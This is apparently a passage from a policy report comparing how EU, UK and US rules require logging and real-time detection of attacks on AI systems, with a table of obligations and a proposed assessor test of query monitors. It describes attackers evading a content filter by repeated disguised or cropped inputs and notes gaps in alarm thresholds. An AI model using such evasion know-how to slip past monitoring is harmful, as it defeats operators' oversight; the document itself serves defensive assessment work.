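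Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works. The Act specifies minimum log fields only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those fields include the input data only for searches that produced a match. Somebody who tests disguises until the system stops recognising him mostly produces failed searches, so a log with only the minimum fields would omit much of the evidence.

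Article 15 requires the provider, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. It names these AI-specific abuses but doesn't say how quickly the provider must detect them. Article 72 requires a plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance after it goes on sale, mainly to check that the system still complies with the Act. This resembles monitoring for drift more than monitoring for attackers.

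### What an assessor could check

The documents differ more in legal force than in what they ask an operator to do:

| Document | Legal force | What to log | Real-time detection | What an assessor could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA-led guidance (2024) | Voluntary | Inputs, outputs, intermediate states, errors | Automatic alerts and timely detection, with no time limit | Log fields; whether repetitive inputs set off an alert |
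| NIST overlay outline (2026) | Draft; the general catalogue binds federal agencies | All activity associated with the deployed model | Yes | Whether tools look for evasion, poisoning and extraction; who receives alerts |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile (2025) | Voluntary; preliminary draft | Left largely to the organisation | Continuous monitoring, as in the general framework | Evidence for each outcome the organisation has chosen |
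| UK code and ETSI standard (2025) | Voluntary | System and user actions | No set speed | Whether logs exist and staff analyse them |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Binding for high-risk systems after the postponement | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | No | Whether the system records events automatically |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | As above | No list | Detection where appropriate, at no set speed | Measures against each named attack |
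| EU AI Act, Article 72 | As above | Data on performance | No | The monitoring plan and proof that staff follow it |

NIST's outline lets each organisation set its own alarm thresholds, and neither the NSA-led guidance nor the EU Act sets any. Two companies with similar content filters could therefore receive the same assessment even if one raised an alarm after five similar pictures and the other after 500. The second company would miss the knife seller, whom the first would probably catch.

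An assessor could test the monitor by opening an ordinary account and sending forty crops of a harmless picture that the operator has agreed to treat as banned. The assessor would send the series once within ten minutes and again at one picture a day, recording when the first alarm came and what staff did about it. The assessor would then run the monitor with the same settings on a month of recorded innocent traffic and count the false alarms. Without this check, an operator could pass the first test by making the monitor far too sensitive.

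Both sides of the dispute have asked for ways to assess the security of models. Comiter wanted researchers to create shared security tests, much like safety tests for cars. Most participants at CSET's workshop wanted policymakers to go beyond writing standards and provide test beds or enable audits. But a company could tune its monitor to a published test, so the assessor would have to vary the test's pictures and timing.

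### American defence and executive rules

The US Congress has moved towards Comiter's idea of binding rules for companies that supply AI to the government, at least at the Pentagon. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the defence act that became law on 18 December 2025, requires the Secretary of Defense to create a security framework for the AI systems the department acquires. The framework must cover continuous monitoring and incident reporting, and include an evaluation of commercial monitoring products. The Secretary must then change the procurement rules, or take similar action, so that contractors have to follow the framework.

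Congress extended existing rules here too, requiring the framework, as far as possible, to draw on NIST's security publications and build on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the department's scheme for checking contractors' security. The content filter's operator would have to comply only if it had a contract with the department. Even then, the filter might not be a priority, because the act puts the most capable AI systems first and requires security in proportion to the risk.

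The act also requires the Secretary to weigh the benefits of new requirements against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. It requires a progress report to Congress within 180 days but sets no deadline for the framework.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Department of Defense until 16 June 2026 to adopt a security policy for all its AI systems, including standards for monitoring them. The policy has to address model extraction, tampering, data leaks and several other threats, two of which, prompt injection and jailbreaks, mainly concern generative models. The list omits evasion, such as an enemy disguising its aircraft from a recognition model. The department could still include evasion, because the list isn't exhaustive and another clause covers "unauthorized manipulation".

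The same section required a report by 31 August 2026 on the department's current practices and their gaps. The report also had to analyse whether commercial tools that protect running AI systems could be useful to the department. Those tools might include query monitors, so the findings could also be relevant to civilian operators if the department published them.

President Trump signed a broader order on 2 June 2026, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order gave officials 30 days to prioritise the cybersecurity of the Defense Department's information systems and of national security systems. It also set up a voluntary framework for cooperating with developers of advanced AI.

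The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* reads the executive order as a sign that the administration prefers to govern AI through cybersecurity and procurement policy rather than a separate regulatory regime. If that is right, an American company with a public-facing classifier is more likely to face monitoring requirements in a government contract than in a general AI law.

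The House Armed Services Committee published a subcommittee's proposals for the next defence act, including a section that would establish a Defense Department programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The programme would help query monitoring most if it accepted reports of suspected probing as well as confirmed break-ins.
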